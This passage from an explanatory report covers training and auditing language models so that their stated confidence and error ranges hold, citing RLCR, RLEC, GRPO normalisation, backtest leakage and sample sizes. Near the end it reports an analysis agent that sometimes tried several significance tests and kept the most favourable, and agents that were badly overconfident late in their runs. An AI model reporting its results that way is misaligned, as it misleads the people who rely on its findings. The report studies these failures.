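|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that judges confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

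The improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. Damani and colleagues left the division out of GRPO, so their results don't show how RLCR would perform with it.

On unfamiliar questions, an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for someone who needs a 90 percent threshold to hold. The model's confidence levels on these questions were also inconsistent. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question across attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100 percent.

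RLCR's prompts never mention a threshold, but its reward accounts for every threshold. Suppose a program releases an answer only if the model's stated confidence, q, is at least t, and scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one. The average score over all t from 0 to 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward. So a model trained with RLCR learns to do well on average across thresholds, as long as a program applies them.

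### Writing the threshold into the prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without the program. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, first described in December 2025, puts a random threshold t between 0 and 1 in each training prompt. Under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The model learned from this score, whereas Moon's later experiments taught a similar rule through example replies.

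Wu and colleagues used GRPO on maths problems to try to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow the threshold in the prompt, but the model declined about equally often whatever the threshold was. It declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where answering could not lower its score. They concluded that random thresholds made the training too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy, and then trained stated confidence instead.

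*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a more specific cause, which is again GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight replies, four right and four wrong, a target of 0.5 gives rewards of 1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the training signals are +1 and −1. A target of 0.9 gives rewards of 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. The signals are (1 + 4)/5 = +1 and (−9 + 4)/5 = −1, the same as at 0.5. Without the division, they would be +5 and −5.

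The effect on abstention is clearest in groups where the model declined half the time. Training then favours declining if the other replies are wrong and answering if they are right. Without the division, these two pushes are equally strong at a target of 0.5. At 0.9, the push towards declining is nine times as strong, so training favours answering overall only if the model is right more than nine times as often as it is wrong. The division makes the pushes equal at every target, so training does little to make the model behave differently at 0.9 than at 0.5.

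A group of replies keeps some information about the target only if it contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals. With equal numbers of each, the signal for refusing is 0 at a target of 0.5 and +0.59 at 0.9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 replies didn't fix Explicit Risk Thresholding.

They also tested the explanation by adding the division back to their own method, which works without it. The model's abstention rates for different targets then became nearly identical. This is good evidence that the division was enough to cause the failure, though each setting had only one training run.

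### Keeping the penalty under control

Removing the division exposes another problem. The penalty t/(1 − t) is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few prompts with high targets can dominate the training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number they choose:

- a right answer earns (1 − t)^b
- a wrong answer loses t(1 − t)^(b − 1)
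- declining earns 0

The expected reward for answering is then (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t). This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the best decision is the same for every b. What changes is the strength of the signal. These are the signals for the group of four right and four wrong answers:

| Method | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| With the division | ±1 | ±1 |
| Without it, b = 0 | ±1 | ±5 |
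| Without it, b = 0.5 | ±0.71 | ±1.58 |
| Without it, b = 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

When He and colleagues kept b at 0, the model soon learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b fixed at 1, the model never learned to distinguish them, even though they had removed the division. Their method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), starts at b = 0 and raises b steadily to 1 by the end of training. This gives the model a strong signal while it learns the targets and smaller updates afterwards.

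The failure at b = 1 is a bit puzzling, because at a target of 0.9 the push towards declining is still nine times as strong as the push towards answering in groups with refusals. Unlike with the division, the target still affects the rewards, so the signal was presumably too weak for the model to learn from in the time available.

### How well does the trained model meet its target?

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them maths problems and half from a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing. The targets ran from 0 to 0.9. On eight other sets of test questions, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the 4B model declined from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still about 9 points below the 90 percent target.

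To measure such failures, they take the amount by which accuracy falls below the target, counting it as 0 if the model meets the target, and average this over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. They call it average overconfidence. Here it is for RLEC and for models trained only to give right answers:

| Test questions | 4B, right answers only | 4B, RLEC | 30B, right answers only | 30B, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
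| All questions pooled | 0.049 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.175 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| Specialist knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 0.292 | 0.259 | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.389 | 0.381 | 0.372 | 0.368 |

The pooled figures look excellent because the easier sets contain more questions. On SimpleQA Verified, RLEC fell short of the target by 0.37 to 0.38 on average, almost as much as ordinary training did. A model that got 8 percent of its answers right at every target would have about the same shortfall as the 4B model.

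He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which makes confidence less useful for separating the questions a model can answer from those it can't. But missing knowledge only explains why the answers were wrong, not why the model answered when it could have declined. A more likely reason is that the training data consisted of maths problems and questions with passages attached, which give a model little practice in noticing that it doesn't remember a fact. RLEC lost about half as many points as the ordinary model, so it apparently declined more often, but both would have scored better by declining every question.

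Average overconfidence also makes RLCR look worse than it was, because He and colleagues set accuracy to zero when a model answers nothing, which counts as missing the target completely. At the 4B size, a model trained with RLCR, with a program applying the threshold, had a shortfall of exactly 0.090 on four of the eight sets, including GSM8K, where it got 93 percent right when it had to answer everything. A model would have a shortfall of 0.090 if it met every target up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9. But a model that declines everything breaks no accuracy target, so the RLCR model probably met its targets at least as well as the RLEC model at this size. It also earned more points, 0.235 per question against 0.214. At the 30B size, the RLEC model did better on both measures, with a pooled shortfall of 0.001 against 0.025 and a score of 0.261 against 0.236.

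A model can have a small shortfall without responding to the target. The 4B version with b fixed at 1 ignored the target, yet its average shortfall across the eight sets was 0.109, slightly lower than RLEC's 0.114.

RLEC offers finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 had the same effect. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01. It kept rising up to a target of 0.95, although the training targets only went up to 0.9.

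### Can one model serve every risk level?

Mohamadi and colleagues got better results by training a separate model for each penalty. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer:

| Penalty | Matching threshold | Questions declined | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
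| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Every model met its threshold on average. This was hard only at a penalty of 10, where the threshold was 91 percent, because a model that answered every question was already right 88.6 percent of the time. At that penalty, the specialist also did better than a model trained with an RLCR-style reward, where a program applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The specialist got 62.9 percent of all questions right and 2.8 percent wrong, while the other model got 42.7 percent right and 2.6 percent wrong.

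They then trained a single model with the penalty written in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. They infer that the single model treated the changing penalties partly as noise around their average.

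He and colleagues describe *Honesty over Accuracy* as arguing that a single model lacks the capacity to serve all risk levels. The paper's current version makes the weaker claim that training a single model to respond fully to the penalty is an open problem. RLEC is strong evidence against the stronger claim, since the abstention rate of one 4B model changed by 30 points.

RLEC's explanation doesn't account for the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that already leaves out the division. Their training may have been too short. They report results up to step 150, whereas He and colleagues' settings imply nearly 600 steps. Under RLEC, the behaviour at a target of 0.9 separated from the rest only around the middle of training. Mohamadi and colleagues' model also made few mistakes to begin with, and it could learn about a penalty only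 from mistakes. Training with RLEC on the same maths problems would show whether either explanation is right.

Until someone does that, a developer could keep several models and send each request to the one whose threshold matches. This needs more storage and offers only a few thresholds. A model trained with a very high penalty can also learn to decline everything, as Mohamadi and colleagues' smaller model did on logic puzzles at a penalty of 20, which corresponds to a threshold of 95 percent.

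### Training a model to give ranges

RLCR, RLEC and the separate models all deal with answers that are right or wrong. When a user asks for a 90 percent range, the probability is fixed and the model has to choose the width, so training needs a different reward. The interval score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is a natural candidate. It is proper, so a model maximises its expected reward by giving the range to which it assigns the requested probability. The requested level sets the multiplier 2/α in this reward, much as the target sets the penalty for a wrong answer in RLEC's rewards.

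GRPO's division would also spoil this reward. In the earlier example, the two ranges are 90 to 110 and 70 to 130, and the truth is either 100 or 120. At a requested level of 90 percent, the narrow range is the better reply if 120 has a probability below 20 percent. At 99 percent, the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, so that probability must be below 2 percent. With the division, the narrow range gets +1 when the truth is 100 and −1 when it is 120, whatever the requested level, so training favours it whenever 120 has a probability below 50 percent.

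Over many updates, this could shrink a range to almost nothing. Lowering the upper end slightly brings a small gain from the narrower range if the truth is below that end, and a much larger loss if the truth is above it. If the gain and the loss count equally, training favours lowering the end until the truth is as likely to be above it as below. The lower end rises to the same point for the same reason, so the model gives its median as a range of zero width.

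Quantile loss, which statisticians use to fit models that predict percentiles, scores each end of the range separately. The upper end u of a 90 percent range should be the 95th percentile. If the truth y is above u, the loss is 0.95 × (y − u), and if it is below, the loss is 0.05 × (u − y). The lower end swaps the two weights. The losses for the two ends add up to the interval score multiplied by α/2, so the best range is the same under both.

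The difference is the size of the penalty for each unit by which a range misses. With the interval score, the penalty is 20 for a 90 percent range and 1,000 for a 99.8 percent range, while with the two quantile losses together it is 1 at every level. Multiplying the interval score by α/2 therefore has roughly the same effect for ranges as setting b = 1 has in RLEC, and it might likewise leave too weak a signal for the model to tell one level from another. Changing gradually from the interval score to quantile loss during training would be the equivalent of RLEC's schedule.

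The division's one use here is to put questions about bicycle spokes and national budgets on the same scale. A developer who removed it could instead take logarithms before scoring, as QuantSightBench does.

A model could also learn to give a whole distribution, for example as a list of percentiles, and a program could read off the range for any requested level. The quantile loss averaged over all percentiles is a proper score for such a forecast, and twice that average is known as the continuous ranked probability score. Training with this score as the reward would be the counterpart of RLCR for numbers, since the reward covers every level and the program applies the requested one.

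In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for answers in words, training Qwen3-8B to give several answers to a question, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On medical cases with more than one plausible diagnosis, a set of three answers contained 0.77 right ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the new model's first-ranked answer was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the RLCR model's answer.

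This training doesn't let the user set the level. As Puri and colleagues point out, the model learns to give the most likely answers, with no guarantee that they cover a fixed share of the probability. For a question with one right answer, three confidences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to only 0.7. A user who wants to be 90 percent sure that the list contains the answer would need a longer list, but the model has learned to stop at three.

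A direct test for ranges would train a model on prompts that request levels from 50 to 99 percent, using the interval score as the reward. It would then check on new questions whether the ranges widen and coverage rises with the requested level. None of the experiments described here did this. RLEC's success with abstention suggests that a model could learn to widen its ranges when the user asks for a higher level, but its results on SimpleQA Verified suggest that coverage could still fall well short on questions unlike those in training.

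## How can someone check whether stated bounds are being met?

To check a stated bound, someone has to ask the model many questions, record its ranges before anyone knows the answers, and count how many ranges contain the true answer. If the user asked for 90 percent coverage, the check needs about 250 questions to have a good chance of detecting that true coverage is only 85 percent. The counting is easy, but it is harder to find questions that resemble the ones users ask and have correct recorded answers that the model can't already have seen.

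### Fixing the question and the wording

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, its answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can check whether that range meets an error bound, because the answer gave no probability that the range would contain the true figure. GPT-5.1 also wrote that its forecast was for the metropolitan area and that the city itself would need a separate estimate. A checkable question specifies the requested probability, the quantity, the unit, the date and the source that will provide the true value. For economic statistics, it should also specify which release counts, since statistical offices revise their figures.

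The result applies only to the kind of questions the auditor asked. A bank that wants to know how far it can trust ranges for its own loan losses should draw a random sample of the requests its staff type. It should also decide in advance which groups to report separately, such as short and long forecasts.

An auditor also needs to choose the prompt carefully. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt calls the model "a calibrated forecasting assistant" and tells it to use "wide intervals" if its search finds nothing relevant. Both instructions may well raise coverage, so a user who leaves them out could get ranges that miss more often than the published ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the confidence that models stated under two answer formats. The average direction of error seems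 to depend less on wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), building the question differently did not change that direction for any of the five models. An auditor can therefore learn about general overconfidence from one wording, but should test several if users will phrase their requests in different ways.

Some replies won't contain a usable range. In pilot runs for *Rescaling confidence* (2026), about 8 percent of confidence statements looked like "85–90" until the prompt required a whole number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes a worse case, in which certain wordings produced so many unreadable replies that an average over all wordings would have silently left out 20 to 25 percent of the stated confidences. If an auditor drops 20 percent of the replies and finds 90 percent coverage in the rest, coverage over all the questions could be anywhere from 72 to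 92 percent. The auditor should decide in advance how to count unusable replies, and counting them as misses is the safest choice for a user who needs a range every time.

### How many misses are too many?

Out of 100 ranges at the 90 percent level, a well-calibrated model misses 16 or more about 4 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, 16 misses are therefore evidence of undercoverage (coverage below the requested level). Fifteen misses don't quite meet that standard, because a well-calibrated model misses 15 or more about 7 percent of the time.

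A hundred questions will expose a bad model but often miss a mediocre one. If true coverage is 80 percent, the audit finds 16 or more misses 87 percent of the time. If it is 85 percent, the audit does so only 43 percent of the time. To raise that chance, called the power of the test, to 80 percent, the auditor needs roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(α(1 − α)) + 0.842 × √(m(1 − m))) / (m − α)]²

questions, where α is the miss rate the user accepts and m is the true one. With α = 0.1 and m = 0.15, this is (0.494 + 0.301)/0.05 squared, or about 250. Here is how the number changes with the requested level:

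| Requested level | Questions needed if misses are 1.5 times as common as promised | If they are twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 110 | 30 |
| 90% | 250 | 70 |
| 95% | 540 | 150 |
| 99% | 2,830 | 790 |

Auditing a request for 99 percent coverage takes many questions because misses are rare. With 100 questions, the auditor would need to see at least four misses before concluding that the model falls short, and a model with 98 percent coverage misses that many only 14 percent of the time.

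Checking coverage separately for each subgroup takes many more questions. QuantSightBench has eight subject areas, and the smallest, education, contains 55 questions. If true coverage in that group were 85 percent, an audit would detect the shortfall less than a third of the time. Testing eight groups separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, also gives a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if every group is fine. Dividing the 5 percent among the eight tests guards against this, but raises the requirement to about 440 questions per group, or 3,500 in all. An auditor who can't get that many questions should still report coverage by group, with the margin of error beside each figure.

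Finding no evidence of undercoverage doesn't prove that a model meets its bound. To prove at the same 5 percent standard that coverage is at least 90 percent, an auditor could accept no more than four misses in 100 questions. A model whose true coverage is exactly 90 percent would pass that test only 2 percent of the time. A more realistic goal is to prove that coverage is above a lower floor, such as 85 percent. That test needs about 280 questions to give a model with 90 percent true coverage an 80 percent chance of passing.

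Small groups may have too little data to prove that a bound is met. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tried to certify, separately for each language, that answers above a confidence threshold were wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The test allowed a 10 percent chance of certifying wrongly, so it needed at least 45 answers, all correct (0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1). The procedure started with a threshold of 0.99, at which no language in the larger of two test sets had more than 26 answers to check. It certified none of the 51 languages. When a user asks for ranges that contain the true value 90 percent of the time, a test that allows a 5 percent chance of certifying wrongly needs at least 29 ranges, all containing the true value. For a 99 percent request, it needs at least 299.

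All these numbers are for independent misses. Suppose 100 questions come in 20 batches of five, each batch about one company, and misses within a batch have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 45 independent questions.

### Checks that need no answers

An auditor can run several tests right away because they don't require knowing the true answers. One is to ask the model for ranges at several confidence levels and check that they are nested, meaning that the range for a higher level contains the range for a lower one. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) quotes a statistician who judged a lack of nesting "theoretically permissible, but practically undesirable". It is hard to justify when a model is reporting its own beliefs. If the model's 90 percent range for a city's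 population is 350,000 to 450,000, there is no reason for its 95 percent range to leave out part of that span.

Published coverage figures can reveal that a model's ranges are inconsistent. In the test by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's coverage fell from 63 percent at the 90 percent level to 59 percent at the 95 percent level. Coverage couldn't have fallen if each 95 percent range had contained the 90 percent range for the same question. So on at least 4 percent of the questions, the 90 percent range included the recorded answer and the 95 percent range didn't. Errors in the answer key can't explain this, because both ranges were checked against the same key.

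Ranges for the same question should also widen by a sensible amount as the confidence level rises. Moon applied the same kind of check to abstention by searching for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one.

Rewording the request is another test, and it can show that a bound is being missed without anyone looking up the answers. If two paraphrases produce ranges that don't overlap, at least one of the ranges is wrong. If this happens on 30 percent of questions, the miss rates for the two wordings must add up to at least 30 percent. They therefore average at least 15 percent, which is more than the 10 percent a 90 percent bound allows. Smaller disagreements are harder to interpret, because a model can also change its reply when it gets the same prompt twice. An auditor can repeat each wording a few times to see how much of the variation is ordinary noise.

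Consistency checks can be more precise when a model states probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores contradictions by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. If a model gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening, a trader who sells a $1 bet on each outcome at those odds collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way. The paper's metric assumes that prices move as the trader bets, which cuts the guaranteed profit here to about 4 cents, and it counts a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. An auditor can apply the same idea to ranges by asking the model, in a new chat, how likely the value is to be above the upper end. For a 90 percent range with equal tails, the answer should be about 5 percent.

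A model can pass all of these tests and still be badly overconfident. If it always answered with its best guess plus or minus 1, 2 and 3 percent for the three levels, its ranges would be nested, widen with the level, and stay the same under any paraphrase that didn't change the guess. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly notes that a constant output would look perfectly stable. Its tests therefore also changed the evidence, to see whether the model's probabilities moved as they should. They mostly did, and ordinary paraphrases did little harm, but reordering the same evidence affected the results. These checks are best used to reject a model with little effort, because showing that its bounds hold requires comparing them with true answers.

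### When the answers leak

The cleanest audit uses questions whose answers don't exist yet, but the auditor may have to wait months for them. Most researchers therefore run a backtest, which asks about past events as if they were still to come. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways the outcome can leak to the model in such a test.

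The choice of questions can reveal the answers in a backtest. If a backtest run in 2025 includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set and 10 percent in another revealed their answers in this way. The same can happen with ranges. If an auditor asks what year something will happen and keeps only the questions that are already settled, the model can safely end every range at the present.

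Another flaw is that questions written from news articles can hint at their answers. Reporters write about things that happened, so the questions can be very specific, like one about a body in a trash can on a named street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one such set without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For numerical questions, the bias might instead lower the model's score, since newspapers are more likely to print figures that surprised people.

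Search tools also leak later information, even when results are filtered by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for 393 settled forecasting questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 percent, a page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's date filter, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. In one case, the search returned a 2016 article about North Korean missiles with a list of related stories beside it that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

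To measure the effect of leaks, El Lahib and colleagues gave the pages to a forecasting model. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. The model averaged 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks. All 93 questions had leaked answers, so the effect would be smaller on a test that also included questions without leaks. Leaks could still make a model appear to meet a bound it misses. If answers leaked for 41 percent of questions and the model's ranges always contained the leaked answers, ranges with a true coverage of 75 percent would appear to cover 85 percent.

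*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date fails because models can't reliably judge whether a fact they know dates from before then. A model may also know about events after its developer's stated training cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months or using the model's release date instead. When the model can search, El Lahib and colleagues recommend a frozen archive of pages, which QuantSightBench has. An archive can't help if the answer was already settled when someone wrote the question.

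### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key do the most harm when the requested level is high. If 1 percent of the recorded answers are wrong and fall outside the ranges, a perfect 99 percent forecaster will have a measured coverage of 98 percent. Its misses will appear twice as common as promised, and it would probably fail an audit with 790 questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for an automated system that looked up outcomes. An audit of 99 percent ranges therefore needs a manual check of the key, starting with the misses. The check should also include a random sample of the hits, because correcting only the misses would bias the result in the model's favour.

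An answer key with errors also rewards the wrong behaviour if a developer uses it to choose between models. Paleka and colleagues work out an example in which 5 percent of yes-or-no outcomes are recorded incorrectly and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster then does best by keeping its stated probabilities between 9 and 91 percent, even when its own, more accurate estimate falls outside that range.

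Approximate answers in the key need their own scoring rule. When the key contains only powers of ten, as in FermiEval, 10¹³ stands for anything from about 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³. The auditor can score the ranges twice, first counting a range as a hit only if it contains 10¹³ itself, then counting it if it overlaps any part of that span. If the two scores lead to different conclusions, the key is too coarse for the audit.

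A simple program can check whether a number lies in a range, but answers in words usually need a language model as grader. El Lahib and colleagues' grader, which rated leaks on a scale from 0 to 4, gave the same rating as people on 76 percent of 134 documents. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, which matters little for a rough count of leaks. But if the target is 90 percent accuracy, a grader that accepts a quarter of wrong answers would make 87 percent accuracy look like 90. Prediction-powered inference can correct the measured accuracy, as it does a count, if people grade a random sample of the same answers.

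Choosing questions for convenience also skews a test. Half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, come from one database of armed conflicts, and those all follow one of two templates. A good result on them is weak evidence that an AI's ranges for a company's sales are reliable. An auditor who samples real requests will find some that can't be scored. The auditor should report how many, because they may well be the vague and difficult ones.

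Paleka and colleagues also warn against trusting the winner of a comparison. In their example, a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a contest has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. The honest forecast is 50 percent, but a forecaster who bets on the higher chance and states two thirds for every event has an even chance of coming first. The honest forecaster comes second however the coin lands. Someone choosing the best of several models should therefore test the winner again on questions from another period, with a new starting date for the forecasts.

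### Can an AI audit itself?

An AI could save all this work if it could tell how reliable its own results are. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex, an agent that writes and runs its own analysis code. They gave it 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed every data set 100 times, with small changes that shouldn't matter to a competent analyst, such as extra irrelevant columns or a hint that the user expected a yes.

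A second agent then reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats, with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of the other runs. The correlation was 0.34, and it was 0.18 on copies of the data in which they had shuffled every column to remove any real relationship. Squaring these correlations gives a rough measure of how much of the variation the estimates explained, about 12 percent and 3 percent.

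The reviewer's estimates mostly lay between 30 and 70. This was a sensible hedge, because the true figures are spread over the whole scale by construction, with one run ranked most positive and another least. So the reviewer wasn't wildly overconfident, but it could hardly tell a typical analysis from a very unusual one. The experiment covers one agent, and it measures whether results repeat, which is easier to check than whether they are right.

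Running the analysis again worked better than asking the agent. For eight of the 11 data sets, about five runs were enough to settle the overall verdict, and the other three needed far more. The shuffled copies of the data were also useful because their correct answer is known to be no. The agent sometimes still reported a strong relationship in them, either because it misread a significance test or tried several tests and kept the most favourable. In six of the 11 data sets, a yes was not well supported, although a single run could produce one in every case.

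An auditor could test an agent's error bounds by shuffling the column of a dataset that records who received a treatment, which makes the true effect zero. If the agent then gives a 95 percent interval for the effect in each of 250 shuffled copies, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain zero. The auditor doesn't need to know the true effect in the original data, but the method only tests the agent on data without an effect.

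Models are also more overconfident when an answer is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should total 100 percent, but they totaled 135 to 243 percent, depending on the method, when the user had supplied the answer, and 198 to 315 percent when the same kind of answer appeared as the model's own. A self-check should therefore at least present the range as someone else's, although the totals were still far too high when the user had supplied the answer.

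Agents that work through many steps have a further problem. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had agents state after each step how likely they were to succeed in the end. Two models answered questions by looking up articles, and two carried out tasks in a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps. These are the differences between average stated confidence and actual success, in percentage points:

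| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Every agent was badly overconfident late in its runs, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 steps. Long runs are mostly the ones going wrong, and the agents apparently didn't treat their slow progress as a warning. Two of the models were underconfident early, so averaging over all steps hid much of the problem. On the household tasks, a formula based only on the number of steps taken predicted success better than either model did, and Llama's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the question task, however, Gemini's confidence separated good runs from bad ones better than the step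 count did. Whether an agent's self-assessment adds anything therefore has to be measured for each use.

### After deployment

An audit covers one model on one set of questions, and both change. So a company that relies on stated ranges should log each request's exact wording, the model version, the requested level, the range and, once it is known, the true value.

If the log gains ten outcomes a week, collecting the 70 needed to notice a drop in coverage from 90 to 80 percent takes seven weeks. Noticing a drop from 90 to 85 percent takes about half a year. Someone who checks the count every week should also use an anytime-valid test, such as the betting-based test in BARGAIN.

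The first outcomes to arrive aren't typical either, because forecasts for next week can be checked long before forecasts for next year and are usually easier. Early coverage will therefore tend to look too good. The auditor can correct for this by comparing only forecasts made equally far ahead. When a system abstains, there is no answer to check. Lin and colleagues advise switching off such controls during an evaluation or correcting for the selection they cause. A company could have the system answer a small random share of the questions it would otherwise decline, and keep those answers for the audit instead of showing them to users.

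In Lin and colleagues' experiments, refitting Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence using a log of 25 completed runs with known outcomes improved its calibration about three quarters of the time. With 200 runs, it nearly always did. Refitting didn't make the confidence better at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

The company that runs a model can see the ranges it gives but seldom learns the true values, so it usually can't check them itself. Its business customers do learn the true values, and can audit the model if they saved the ranges. Combining many customers' results would give large enough samples to check ranges requested at 99 percent confidence and results for small subgroups, but customers would have to share figures such as sales and losses, and those willing to share might not be typical. When someone asks a chatbot for a range at home, probably nobody ever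 compares it with the true value.

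## What goes wrong when a stated bound is missed and nobody notices?

People who rely on ranges that miss too often take more risk than they meant to, and nothing in the reply warns them, because a range with a 75 percent chance of containing the truth looks the same as one with a 90 percent chance. A single miss doesn't expose the problem, since one in ten 90 percent ranges should miss anyway. The true value may also arrive months after the decision, or never. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, point out that this delay also affects what forecasters say, because listeners can reward precision immediately but can reward accuracy only once they know the truth.

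### How misses add up

Many plans rely on several ranges at once. Suppose a budget has ten items, each with a 90 percent range, and the misses are independent. If each range does have a 90 percent chance of containing the actual cost, all ten hold with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so even then the planner should expect about one miss. If the chance is 75 percent, all ten hold only 6 percent of the time, and the planner should expect two or three misses.

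These figures change if the errors share a cause. Suppose a recession comes one year in five, and each range holds 35 percent of the time in recession years and 85 percent in other years. Average coverage is still 75 percent. All ten ranges hold 16 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if the misses were independent, but six or more miss together 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent. A reserve that can absorb two or three overruns would fall far short in about one year in seven.

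### Would a second model catch the error?

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That contrast may be exaggerated, because Spiro measures error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). By that measure, forecasters who all said 50 percent for every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors, even though 50 percent is the right forecast.

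Tests with a single right answer avoid this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2 percent. The expected share based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3 percent. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

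Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. None of these tests used ranges, but if models also share errors about numbers, two overlapping ranges could easily both be wrong.

### Choosing the narrowest range

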